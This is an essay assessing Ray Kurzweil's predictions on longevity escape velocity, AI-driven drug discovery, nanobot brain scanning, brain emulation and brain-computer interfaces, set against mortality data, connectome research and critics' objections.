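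A second study, *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), forecast lifespans by birth year instead of calendar year, for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. It used six forecasting methods so that the result would not depend on any one of them. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Cohort Life Expectancy is no Longer Rising as Quickly* (2025) reports that average lifespan rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For the later generations, it is forecast to rise by two and a half to three and a half months, a slowdown of 37% to 52%. None of these generations is forecast to reach an average of 100, and the old pace would not return even if adult death rates fell twice as fast as forecast.

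More than half of that slowdown comes from smaller gains in survival among children under five, according to Andrade and colleagues. So few young children now die that there is little room for further improvement. This weakens forecasts that extend the twentieth-century curve, as Kurzweil's do, but it is little evidence about whether doctors could slow ageing.

Recent studies find the same slowdown. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities*, a 2025 review, dates the stall in many rich countries to around 2012 and links some of the later problems to government austerity, so biology is only part of the explanation. Zheng, van Raalte and Sasson (2026) studied 20 countries in *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries* and measured the average number of years people lose by dying when they do. That figure fell by only 0.3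 years between 2010 and 2019, and did not fall at all in Canada or the United States.

Longevity researchers mostly accepted Olshansky's numbers but disputed his conclusion. De Grey complained that the paper's title called breakthroughs "implausible" without giving a reason they would not happen. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), the biologist William Mair pointed out that nobody had tried to slow human ageing during the years the study covered, so the data could not show whether it was possible. Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150, said the paper did not affect the bet. He and Olshansky had always agreed that reaching that age would take a breakthrough.

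They are right that death records cannot rule out a new kind of treatment. But for the same reason, Kurzweil cannot use past gains to date the breakthrough, so his forecast for 2032 has to rest on what AI and the new treatments can do.

### Drugs by design

Kurzweil predicts that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce some of the key evidence on a drug's safety and effectiveness in hours instead of years. He expects simulated trials to replace human ones gradually, because a computer could test a drug on far more virtual patients, with many more combinations of age and illness. He accepts that a simulation might miss something and lead to the approval of a dangerous drug, but he thinks the technology will prevail.

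Kurzweil's favourite example is Moderna's Covid vaccine. He told Science Friday that the company had chosen it from billions of possibilities in two days, using simulated trials. Moderna did settle on the design in two days, in January 2020, but it was building on years of research on related viruses. It then took eleven months to test the vaccine on about 30,000 people and get it authorised by American regulators, even in an emergency with almost unlimited money and a disease that infected volunteers within weeks.

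AI has clearly sped up the early stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on that target. The company took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a molecule ready for safety studies. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but each group had about 18 patients, and only a larger and longer trial can show whether the drug extends life.

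Drugs that AI helped to discover have had less success in later trials. A 2024 count by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 such drugs succeeded in the first phase of human testing, which mainly checks safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as usual. AI therefore seems better at making safe molecules than at choosing the right biological target, though ten drugs are too few to be sure. Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its lead drug for a brain blood-vessel disease in 2025 when early signs of benefit did not last.

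Regulators already accept some simulated evidence. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed developers of artificial pancreases to test their software on 300 virtual people with diabetes instead of on animals. The simulator works well because scientists can measure glucose and insulin every few minutes and understand how they affect each other. A 2022 US law removed the general requirement for animal tests of new drugs, and in 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace many of these tests with computer models and human cells. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method that uses AI to forecast how each patient would do without treatment, so that some trials can put fewer people on placebo.

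These changes replace animals or reduce the number of patients in a trial, but companies must still test new drugs on people. To simulate an ageing trial, a computer would need to predict how a drug changes the heart, brain, immune system and much else over decades, and scientists do not have the data to build or check such a model. Kurzweil cites AlphaFold, the AI program that predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. A protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, but they cannot tell from the shape whether blocking that protein for ten years will keep someone alive.

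### Treatments aimed at ageing itself

The most ambitious approach is partial reprogramming. Cells carry chemical marks that switch genes on and off, and the pattern changes with age. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell, which also resets many of the marks. Researchers try to stop the process partway, so that a skin cell becomes a younger skin cell. If it goes too far, the cell loses its specialised function and may form a tumour.

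*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay, lists reprogramming among several methods that have lengthened animals' lives. In one experiment, published in 2024, researchers gave three of the four proteins to very old mice. The treated mice lived a median of about 18 more weeks, compared with 9 for untreated mice. The treatment roughly doubled their remaining time but lengthened their whole lives by only about 7%.

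Human testing has only just begun. In January 2026, American regulators cleared Life Biosciences to try the same three proteins in people with glaucoma or a related disease of the optic nerve. A virus carries the genes into one eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic that switches them on. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and partly sealed off from the rest of the body. The trial mainly tests safety, and success would still leave the problem of treating every other organ. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 paper co-written by a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that anyone can reprogram the whole body without serious side effects.

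Other approaches have reached more people, with modest results:

| Treatment | Human trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin, which lengthens life in mice | 114 healthy adults, 48 weeks | No significant change in deep belly fat, the main measure; women on the higher dose gained some muscle |
| UBX0101, meant to clear worn-out "senescent" cells | 183 people with arthritis of the knee, 12 weeks | No better than placebo for pain |
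| Eating less | About 220 adults, two years | One measure of the pace of ageing slowed by 2% to 3%; two others did not change |
| Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity | 17,604 overweight people with heart disease, about three years | 19% fewer deaths |

Semaglutide has by far the strongest evidence, although its makers did not design it to slow ageing. Its 19% reduction in deaths equals two years of the 10% annual fall that de Grey's condition for escape velocity requires. To keep up that pace, researchers would need to find an equally effective drug about every two years, and each one would have to work for everyone and add to the benefits of all the earlier ones.

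### Waiting for people not to die

AI could plausibly break the historical trend. The death records come from a period when doctors treated diseases one at a time. Age is the biggest risk factor for most of those diseases, so a drug that slowed ageing could reduce many of them together. Since the risk of death rises about 10% with each year of age, even an imperfect drug that made people's bodies seven years younger would halve their risk and give scientists about seven years to find the next improvement. AI can help by suggesting more targets and designing drugs for them faster. In FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz argues that this could be enough to reach escape velocity.

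Medicine can also move fast when doctors know exactly what is wrong. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made for that child's mutation, about six months after the diagnosis. Within weeks the team could see that the baby's body was handling protein better, a sign that the drug was working.

Olshansky supports research on slowing ageing, but he called longevity escape velocity "voodoo demography" in a November 2026 interview with Popular Mechanics. According to 24 Kanal, he objects that researchers must compare deaths from all causes in treated and untreated people, which could take decades. Researchers can't confirm that a drug adds 20 years of life until people have lived those years.

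Even a much smaller effect is hard to detect. Suppose a drug reduced deaths among 65-year-olds by 10%, the reduction that escape velocity would require every year. Only about 1.4% of them would die in a year without the drug, so a one-year trial would need more than 200,000 people to detect the difference reliably. A longer trial could be smaller. Researchers have planned one for metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, which would follow 3,000 people for six years and count new diseases as well as deaths. They spent about a decade trying to raise the money, partly because no company can profit much from such an old drug.

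A reliable test of biological age would help more than a faster way to design drugs. Researchers could then test people before and after a few months of treatment, and AI could learn from the results. Several "ageing clocks" already estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA, but they often disagree, as they did in the calorie restriction trial. Scientists also need to show that people live longer when a drug lowers their estimated biological age, which means waiting to see how long they live.

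If Kurzweil's date is right for the population as a whole, the effect should be visible in ordinary death statistics. The American death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, fell by about 17% between 2000 and 2024, or less than 1% a year. By 2032, death rates among older people would have to be falling by about 10% a year. If only a small, careful minority reached escape velocity, the effect would not be visible in national figures, and researchers would need to follow those people for years to detect it.

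## Scanning a brain from the inside

Kurzweil's fourth bridge, backing up the mind, requires a recording of the brain detailed enough for a computer to run. Scanners outside the skull cannot make one, because each dot in their pictures covers thousands of neurons. A scanner beside a neuron could record far more detail, but pushing one to every point in the brain would destroy the brain. To avoid this damage, Kurzweil imagined scanners that travel in the blood, as he told Zacks (2000) in *The Story of the 21st Century*.

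In *The Web Within Us*, Kurzweil (1999) predicted that the technology would be ready by 2030. The version in Partisan Review (2000) has these steps:

1. Billions of nanobots enter the brain's blood vessels.
2. They divide up the capillaries, so that together they pass close to every neuron.
3. Each nanobot records the neurons and connections near it.
4. The nanobots share their results over a wireless network, which also reaches computers outside the body.
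5. Those computers combine the results into a database of the whole brain.

Kurzweil told Zacks that all of this was already feasible "except for the size and the cost". The smallest devices he could cite were "smart dust", sensors with tiny computers, about a millimetre across.

Kurzweil suggested that researchers could use the database to learn how human brains work in general, for which they would need only enough of each region to recognise its repeating patterns. They could also use it to copy a particular person, which would require every connection. Kurzweil (2000) imagined a copy of his own brain running in 2035 and acting as if it were him, though this would not settle whether it was him.

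Kurzweil once thought engineers could copy a person by understanding only local processes, such as how one neuron responds to another. By 2005 he thought this was unlikely to work in practice, because nobody could tell which details to record without first learning what they do. Copying a person therefore depends on understanding brains in general.

### Where the numbers come from

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that modelling human intelligence in general would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) and 10¹³ bits of memory. For the computing estimate, he took parts of the nervous system that engineers had already imitated and scaled them up:

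- The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that image processing in the retina takes about 10⁹ computer instructions a second. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the tissue that does this work, which gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.
- Lloyd Watts, who modelled hearing, needed about 10¹¹ cps to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴.
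- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, used 10⁸ cps. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil then rounded up to 10¹⁶ to be safe. His examples all come from sensing and movement, so they are a weak guide to how much computation is needed for language or planning.

For memory, he started from estimates that an expert learns about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as chess positions. He assumed that this was 1% of what the person knew, and that each chunk took a million bits:

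10⁵ chunks × 100 × 10⁶ bits = 10¹³ bits

The million bits came from his experience of building pattern-recognition software, and nobody has measured the equivalent in a brain.

To copy one person, he counted connections instead:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each = 10¹⁴ connections

10¹⁴ connections × about 100 signals a second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹ cps

10¹⁴ connections × 10⁴ bits each = 10¹⁸ bits, or 125 petabytes

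Current estimates also put the number of connections in the hundreds of trillions. The figures of 1,000 calculations and 10,000 bits are much less certain, because they depend on how much of a neuron's chemistry matters.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁹ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and uploading to succeed by the end of that decade. At the sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book, $1,000 will not buy that much computing until about 2045. Large companies don't have to wait that long, because a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can already do about 10²⁰ simple operations a second. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the links between chips, but a shortage of biological data holds models back even more.

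### A robot in a crowded brain

In *The Singularity is Far* (2011), the neuroscientist David Linden objected that a nanobot seven micrometres across could not get through brain tissue without wrecking it. He compared it to a Volkswagen crossing a car park full of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with vital cables filling the gaps. The nanobot would also need a power source and a way to escape microglia, cells that attack foreign objects in the brain. Linden called these problems enormous but not unsolvable.

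Kurzweil had already considered part of this objection in 2005. Three of his seven suggestions left the nanobots in the capillaries, which are wide enough for blood cells. In one of these, a nanobot would reach the neurons with an arm less than 20 nanometres thick and up to 50 micrometres long. The arm would have to pierce the blood–brain barrier, the tightly packed cells lining the brain's blood vessels. Linden's car park is a bigger problem for suggestions that send whole nanobots into the tissue. In one of those, borrowed from Freitas, the nanobot burrows out of the capillary and repairs the damage behind it.

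An arm that thin might fit, because the gaps between brain cells are typically a few tens of nanometres wide. But it would be 2,500 times as long as it was thick and would have to find its way through a maze of these gaps. If ten billion nanobots shared the work, each would have to examine about 10,000 connections.

Kurzweil also suggested that nanobots could stay in the capillaries and use light to image the connections. An ordinary light microscope blurs details smaller than about 200 nanometres, however close it gets. The gap between two neurons at a synapse, the junction where one signals to the other, is about 20 nanometres wide. Researchers who map synapses mostly use electron microscopes, which need a vacuum and dead tissue. Some specialised light microscopes can show finer detail in living mouse brains, but only near the surface and with large lasers. In 2000, no existing instrument,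 even at full size, could have recorded all the necessary detail in a living brain, so size and cost were not the only obstacles.

Getting the data out would be difficult too. With the ultrasound links that Hogg and Freitas proposed, ten billion nanobots could each pass on their share of 10¹⁸ bits in about three hours, but only to a neighbour a tenth of a millimetre away. Sending all the data out of the head would then take 32 years over a connection carrying a billion bits a second, or 12 days over one a thousand times faster.

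Kurzweil argued that slight changes in the brain during the scan would not matter, since people still recognise a friend after weeks apart. That is reasonable for a scan lasting minutes or even days. But a scan lasting years would combine parts of the brain as they were at very different times, and the result might not match the person at any age.

### More data and more insight

Linden's other objection was that data grow exponentially but insight only linearly. He gave the example of the Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in a mouse's brain. Researchers find it very useful, he wrote, but it has led to few sudden breakthroughs.

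When a critic in the magazine *Commentary* made a similar complaint about brain scanning, Kurzweil replied that the complaint was inconsistent with the doubling he saw every year. This does not answer Linden, who agreed that the data was growing. *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (Cannon, 2011) offered a better defence, that engineers might copy a brain in enough detail without understanding it. That would avoid Linden's argument, but Kurzweil had rejected the idea six years earlier.

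Linden had no way to measure insight, so his claim that it grows linearly was as much an impression as Kurzweil's claim that it grows exponentially. So far, Linden has been right about the schedule. Kurzweil predicted that scientists would understand every brain region in detail by 2025, but they do not yet understand any region of the human cortex that well.

### What a small genome proves

In 2010 the biologist P. Z. Myers attacked Kurzweil's argument that the small size of the human genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. Kurzweil had calculated that the genome's 800 million bytes compress to about 50 million. He said roughly half of those compressed bytes describe the brain, and he equated that half with a million lines of computer code.

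Myers answered in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome contains molecular tools, not a design for the brain. The brain takes shape as billions of cells use those tools to respond to one another. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control how cells grow and multiply. Biologists could not infer its role from its sequence, so they worked it out by testing how it affected other proteins. Myers called predicting the shapes of proteins an unsolved problem. AI can now do this for most proteins, but a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything the protein does.

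Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed building a brain from its genome. He had mentioned the genome to answer people who thought an equivalent system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain's structure is repetitive, with about ten billion copies of a module made of four types of neuron in the cerebellum and about a billion copies of a more complicated one in the cortex.

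In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) quoted this reply and rejected it. He wrote that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of a process that keeps adding information. Counting the transistors in a processor does not show how much information is in the games that run on it. Neurons of the same type may look alike, but each has its own shape and connections, and anyone copying a particular person would have to reproduce those differences.

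Kurzweil was right that a short set of rules can produce a very large structure. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he explained that genes set up processes that begin randomly and then organise themselves, and estimated that the brain's connections contain a million times as much information as the genome. The inherited part of the design must fit into the genome and the egg cell that reads it. But running those rules on a computer would require simulating the egg's chemistry and the growth of billions of cells.

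Language models illustrate both sides of the argument. A programmer can write the code to train one in a few hundred lines, which supports Kurzweil's point that a simple design can produce complicated behaviour. But nobody can work out the billions of numbers in the trained model from that code alone, which supports Myers.

The size of the genome is therefore modest evidence that scientists can learn the brain's general principles, but it does not make copying a person any easier. Identical twins begin with nearly the same genome but have different memories, so an upload needs information that the genome does not contain.

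Myers also pointed out that Kurzweil had not measured how much scientists already knew about the brain or how much they still had to learn. Without those figures, an exponential curve cannot give a date. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) accepted Kurzweil's account of broad technological progress but doubted that it could predict when a particular problem would be solved.

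### Slicing dead brains instead

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called slicing a frozen brain the "most immediately accessible" way to scan one, though he preferred nanobots. His early example, in *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* (Kurzweil, 2000), was an executed murderer whose body researchers had sliced and photographed. The resulting 10 billion bytes of pictures were much too coarse to show synapses.

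Neuroscientists have since made slicing work at the necessary scale, usually with chemically preserved tissue. They cut the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

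| Tissue | Published | Cells | Synapses | Images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 neurons | About 7,000 | Photographs on film | More than ten years |
| Adult fruit fly brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | About 50 million | About 100 terabytes | About 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | 57,000, including 16,000 neurons | About 150 million | 1.4 petabytes | 326 days of imaging |
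| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | More than 200,000, including neurons | About 523 million | 1.6 petabytes | About six months of imaging |

Only the worm and fly maps cover whole brains. The cortex maps cover small pieces, and people had thoroughly proofread only a small share of the neurons in them by publication. The mouse project also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the animal watched videos, so researchers can compare those neurons' activity with their connections. In 2025, a group led by the Janelia research campus in Virginia released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons.

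The cost of mapping neurons has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in all. Recent work on young zebrafish costs around $100 per neuron. For mammals, it may be cheaper still to make the tissue swell in a gel until a light microscope can show its synapses. This method also lets researchers label particular molecules, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

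Scaling up the human sample gives an idea of how much data a whole brain would produce. The brain's volume is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 1.2 × 10⁶ = 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes, or about 1.3 × 10²² bits

That is 13,000 times Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁸ bits, but the pictures contain a lot that a finished model would not need. The same sample implies about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the whole brain. Identifying the neuron on the receiving end of each would take 37 bits, so a bare list of connections would need less than 10¹⁶ bits. Kurzweil's total leaves more than 5,000 bits for the strength and chemistry of each synapse, so it is a plausible size for the finished model.

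Time and money are harder problems. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, for mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading the map would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

At those prices, proofreading the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost between $9 trillion and $26 trillion. A human brain also has about 2,500 times the volume of a mouse's, so the same 20 microscopes would need more than 12,000 years to image it. Better software and more microscopes would reduce both figures. One promising idea is to give each neuron its own combination of proteins, a barcode that helps software match up the neuron's broken pieces.

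### From a map to a working brain

A connectome shows which neurons can signal to each other, but researchers must also find out how each neuron responds. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Kurzweil wants an emulation for uploading.

Fruit flies have provided the most encouraging results. In 2024, a team including Philip Shiu, who also worked on the emulation report, published a model of almost the entire fly brain. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, adding up its incoming signals and firing when the total reaches a threshold. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signals spread to the neurons that extend a fly's mouthparts to feed. About nine in ten of the predictions the team checked agreed with experiments on real flies.

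Another 2024 model, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, used the wiring of the fly's visual system. The connectome did not supply all the properties of the neurons, so the researchers adjusted the missing ones until the model could detect movement. The model's neurons then responded much as real neurons had in 26 earlier studies of flies.

Feeding and motion detection follow fairly direct routes from the senses, which makes them easier to predict than most behaviour. Shiu's model left out learning and most of the chemical signals that change a fly's behaviour when it is hungry or tired. Such omissions can matter because two networks with identical wiring can behave very differently if their neurons have different properties, as Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in theoretical work published in 2025. Recordings from a small share of the neurons can greatly reduce the uncertainty.

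Researchers have also begun connecting brain models to simulated bodies. In 2025 Janelia and Google DeepMind published a detailed virtual fly that could walk and fly, but they controlled it with artificial neural networks trained for the purpose rather than a connectome. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems linked a body to Shiu's brain model, and the virtual fly walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model helped select the action, and separate software computed the leg movements. This was an impressive combination of existing parts, but it did not show that a connectome alone could control a fly.

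A map of a brain's wiring can leave out much of how the brain works, as research on the worm shows. Scientists have had its connectome for forty years, but their models still reproduce only particular behaviours. In 2023 a Princeton group activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the responses in others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often spread differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel outside synapses.

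An electron microscope shows the size and shape of a synapse, which gives some idea of its strength, but it shows little about the receptors that receive chemical signals or the channels that control a neuron's electrical behaviour. Scientists also disagree about how much detail an emulation needs about glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the direct electrical links between neurons.

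Recordings from a living brain could fill in many of the missing properties, but no method has captured every electrical pulse from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording to remain limited in large brains for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to infer much of what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. They can't yet do this reliably. If Kurzweil's nanobots worked, they would have an advantage because they could record both the wiring and the activity of the same living person's brain.

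The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, could be possible within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human brain emulation a matter of "when, not if", but says it is probably a few decades away.

### Keeping a brain until someone can scan it

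People who expect to die before uploading is possible could try to preserve their brains. Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy developed a method that pumps a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the brain's proteins in place, then adds antifreeze and cools the brain to about −135 °C. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded prizes for preserving a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, after electron microscope images showed well-preserved synapses. The fixative makes biological revival essentially impossible, so the method makes sense only for people who hope to have their brains scanned.

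A preserved brain has no electrical activity, but long-term memories can survive without it. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that their brains show no measurable activity for about half an hour, and the patients wake up with their memories. This suggests the brain stores long-term memories in its physical structure, though it does not show which parts of that structure a scan must record.

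In a survey of 312 neuroscientists published in 2025, about 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. The respondents' median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could recover memories from a brain preserved with a method like McIntyre and Fahy's. Their median date for human brain emulation was about 2125, much later than Kurzweil expects.

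### How fast brain scanning has improved

Kurzweil predicted nanobot scanning for about 2030 and uploading for about 2040, so neither forecast has failed yet, but people can already check the growth rates he based them on. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution of scanners outside the skull, measured by volume, was doubling every year. The best scans then showed details about a millimetre across. Twenty years of doubling would have reduced this to a hundredth of a millimetre, small enough to show many individual neurons. The smallest details visible in the sharpest scans of living human brains are still a few tenths of a millimetre wide.

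Recording from inside the skull has improved faster, but still not at Kurzweil's rate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of neural activity scientists can record, counting both the number of neurons and the recording speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Doubling every year would have increased it about 130,000-fold.

Connectomes have grown from 302 neurons in 1986 to 139,255 in 2024, doubling every 4.3 years on average. At that pace, researchers would finish mapping a human brain around 2107. But two maps are a poor basis for a trend, and AI has recently made tracing neurons much faster. If the number of neurons doubled every year from 2024, researchers would finish mapping a mouse brain by 2033 and a human brain in about 2043, a few years after Kurzweil expected uploading to work. Progress on the mouse brain will therefore be an early test of whether anything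 like his schedule is still possible.

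## Linking the neocortex to the cloud

Kurzweil expects that once nanobots can work inside the brain, they will connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud. This link is what he means by merging with machines. The nanobots would enter through the capillaries, detect what groups of neurons were doing, send that information to the cloud and bring back a response. In an extract from his 2024 book, included in *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, he places this in the 2030s and says it will involve "the upper ranges of our neocortices". Simulated neurons in the cloud would extend a person's most abstract thinking.

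Kurzweil has pushed his forecast back a little. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) predicted that billions of nanobots would be communicating with neurons by 2029. By the time of Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he was predicting this for the 2030s. The expected gain in intelligence has changed more. Around 2011 he told WNYC Studios that the overall intelligence of the "human/machine civilization" would grow a billionfold by 2045, but in a 2024 interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he said a millionfold.

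Besides faster reasoning, Kurzweil expects people to become funnier, sexier and better at expressing love, as Miles reports in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*.

### A hierarchy of patterns

Kurzweil's 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, explains why he thinks extra neocortex would help. He argues that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognizers, each made of roughly 100 neurons, which all work in much the same way. In reading, the lowest recognizers respond to the strokes of letters. Their output feeds recognizers for letters, which feed recognizers for words. Signals also travel downwards. After the reader sees A, P, P and L, the recognizer for "apple" makes the recognizer for E easier to trigger, so the reader can make out a smudged E.

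Kurzweil thinks the same process continues up to ideas such as irony, and that people learn by forming new links between recognizers. His "upper ranges" are the top of this hierarchy of ideas and are different from the six physical layers of cells that anatomists see in the neocortex. He told *Fortune* that people last gained neocortex when *Homo sapiens* evolved, and he thinks that growth made language and art possible. Connecting the neocortex to the cloud would let the hierarchy grow again without a bigger skull.

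The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that only the theory's name was new, because the theory itself resembled a 1980 model of vision and later work by the inventor Jeff Hawkins. He added that computer programs based on similar ideas had often performed poorly. In 2014, Marcus and two colleagues, one of them a neuroscientist, argued in *Science* that the cortex probably uses many kinds of elementary computation. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that pattern recognition might explain perception but not emotion, imagination or reasoning.

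The anatomical evidence for Kurzweil's repeating unit is weak. He drew on the idea of cortical columns, vertical groups of neurons that Vernon Mountcastle described in the 1950s. In 2005 the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams concluded that columns differ between species and even between members of the same species, and that nobody had found a function for them. Kurzweil's figures also imply 30 billion neurons in the neocortex, but a 2009 count found only about 16 billion in the whole cerebral cortex.

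Some experiments suggest that different parts of the cortex can learn to do similar work. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the area that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could see with it, though less sharply. Stacked layers in artificial neural networks can also learn increasingly abstract features. Kurzweil deserves some credit for this, although his book favoured hidden Markov models, which neural networks soon overtook in his own field of speech recognition.

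Engineers can train new layers on top of an existing artificial network because they can read every value in the old layers exactly, which nobody can yet do with a brain.

### Replacing the senses

The nanobots would also create virtual reality from within the nervous system. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagined them sitting in the capillaries beside every connection coming from the senses. They would do nothing while a person was experiencing the real world. When the person wanted to enter a virtual one, they would suppress the signals from the eyes, ears and skin and replace them with artificial ones. If the person decided to walk, the nanobots would intercept the commands to the muscles, keep the real legs still and move a virtual pair. They could also trigger emotions.

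He expected that around 2030 people called "experience beamers" would use the same technology to transmit everything they sensed, and everything they felt if they wished, for others to plug into. In 2002 he conceded that the daily lives of many beamers might not be "all that compelling", so he expected recorded highlights to be available too.

The brain does something similar during a vivid dream. The brainstem blocks most commands to the muscles while the sleeper experiences moving around. No device can produce this state on demand.

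The amount of data would be manageable, at least for vision. A 2006 estimate put the output of a human retina at about 10 million bits a second, well within the capacity of a home internet connection. Delivering each signal to the right place is much harder, because each optic nerve has about a million fibres, most of them around a thousandth of a millimetre thick and packed side by side.

Kurzweil argued that electronics could communicate with neurons at a distance, citing "neuron transistors" from Germany's Max Planck Institute that he said had controlled the movements of a living leech. But in the experiments Peter Fromherz and colleagues published, leech neurons sat directly on a chip. A nanobot in a capillary would usually be farther from the neurons, on the other side of the vessel wall.

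The best argument for Kurzweil's idea is that brains can make sense of crude signals. A cochlear implant uses at most 22 electrodes in place of about 30,000 nerve fibres, yet many users can follow speech over the phone. Artificial vision is less advanced. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could recognise some letters and simple shapes. In 2019 a Stanford group used lasers to activate about 20 chosen neurons in mice, and the mice behaved as if they had seen stripes. Kurzweil's idea requires that precision, but the mice had genetically modified neurons and a window in the skull.

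Experience beaming would also require translation between people, because no two retinas or brains have the same arrangement of cells. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people watched a game like Tetris and told a third person whether to turn a block. Electrodes on the scalp detected the senders' decisions, and a magnetic pulse made the receiver see a flash for yes. The receiver got one bit of information from each sender and none of the sender's experience. Groups made the right move 81% of the time.

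### Brain–computer interfaces in 2026

Brain–computer interfaces are devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it. Today they mainly help people with paralysis. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, has the most ambitious programme. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (November 2026) that more than 30 people had taken part in its studies. American regulators had just approved its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. A surgeon places the implant in the skull, and a robot inserts its flexible threads into the brain.

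| Device | Tested in | Channels | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1, threads in the cortex | More than 30 people | 1,024 | 8 bits a second when its first user moved a cursor |
| Synchron Stentrode, inside a vein near the motor cortex | 10 people in its first two trials | 16 | 14 and 20 characters a minute for two early users, who moved the cursor with their eyes |
| University of California, Davis speech decoder, electrodes in the cortex | One man | 256 | About 56 words a minute |
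| BISC, a thin chip under the skull | Pigs and monkeys | 65,536 electrodes, 1,024 of them at once | Sends 108 million bits a second |

Vance's *The Merge* is about Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first user. Most of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after surgery, but better software raised his score to 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using an ordinary mouse.

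Speech decoders have made the most impressive progress. As a person tries to speak, electrodes record from the brain area that controls the mouth and tongue, and a neural network converts the activity into basic speech sounds. A language model then converts these sounds into the most likely words. In 2024 the Davis team reported 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words for a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He has since used the system at home for thousands of hours. People usually talk at about 150 words a minute, nearly three times the man's rate, although Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes speeds approaching natural conversation.

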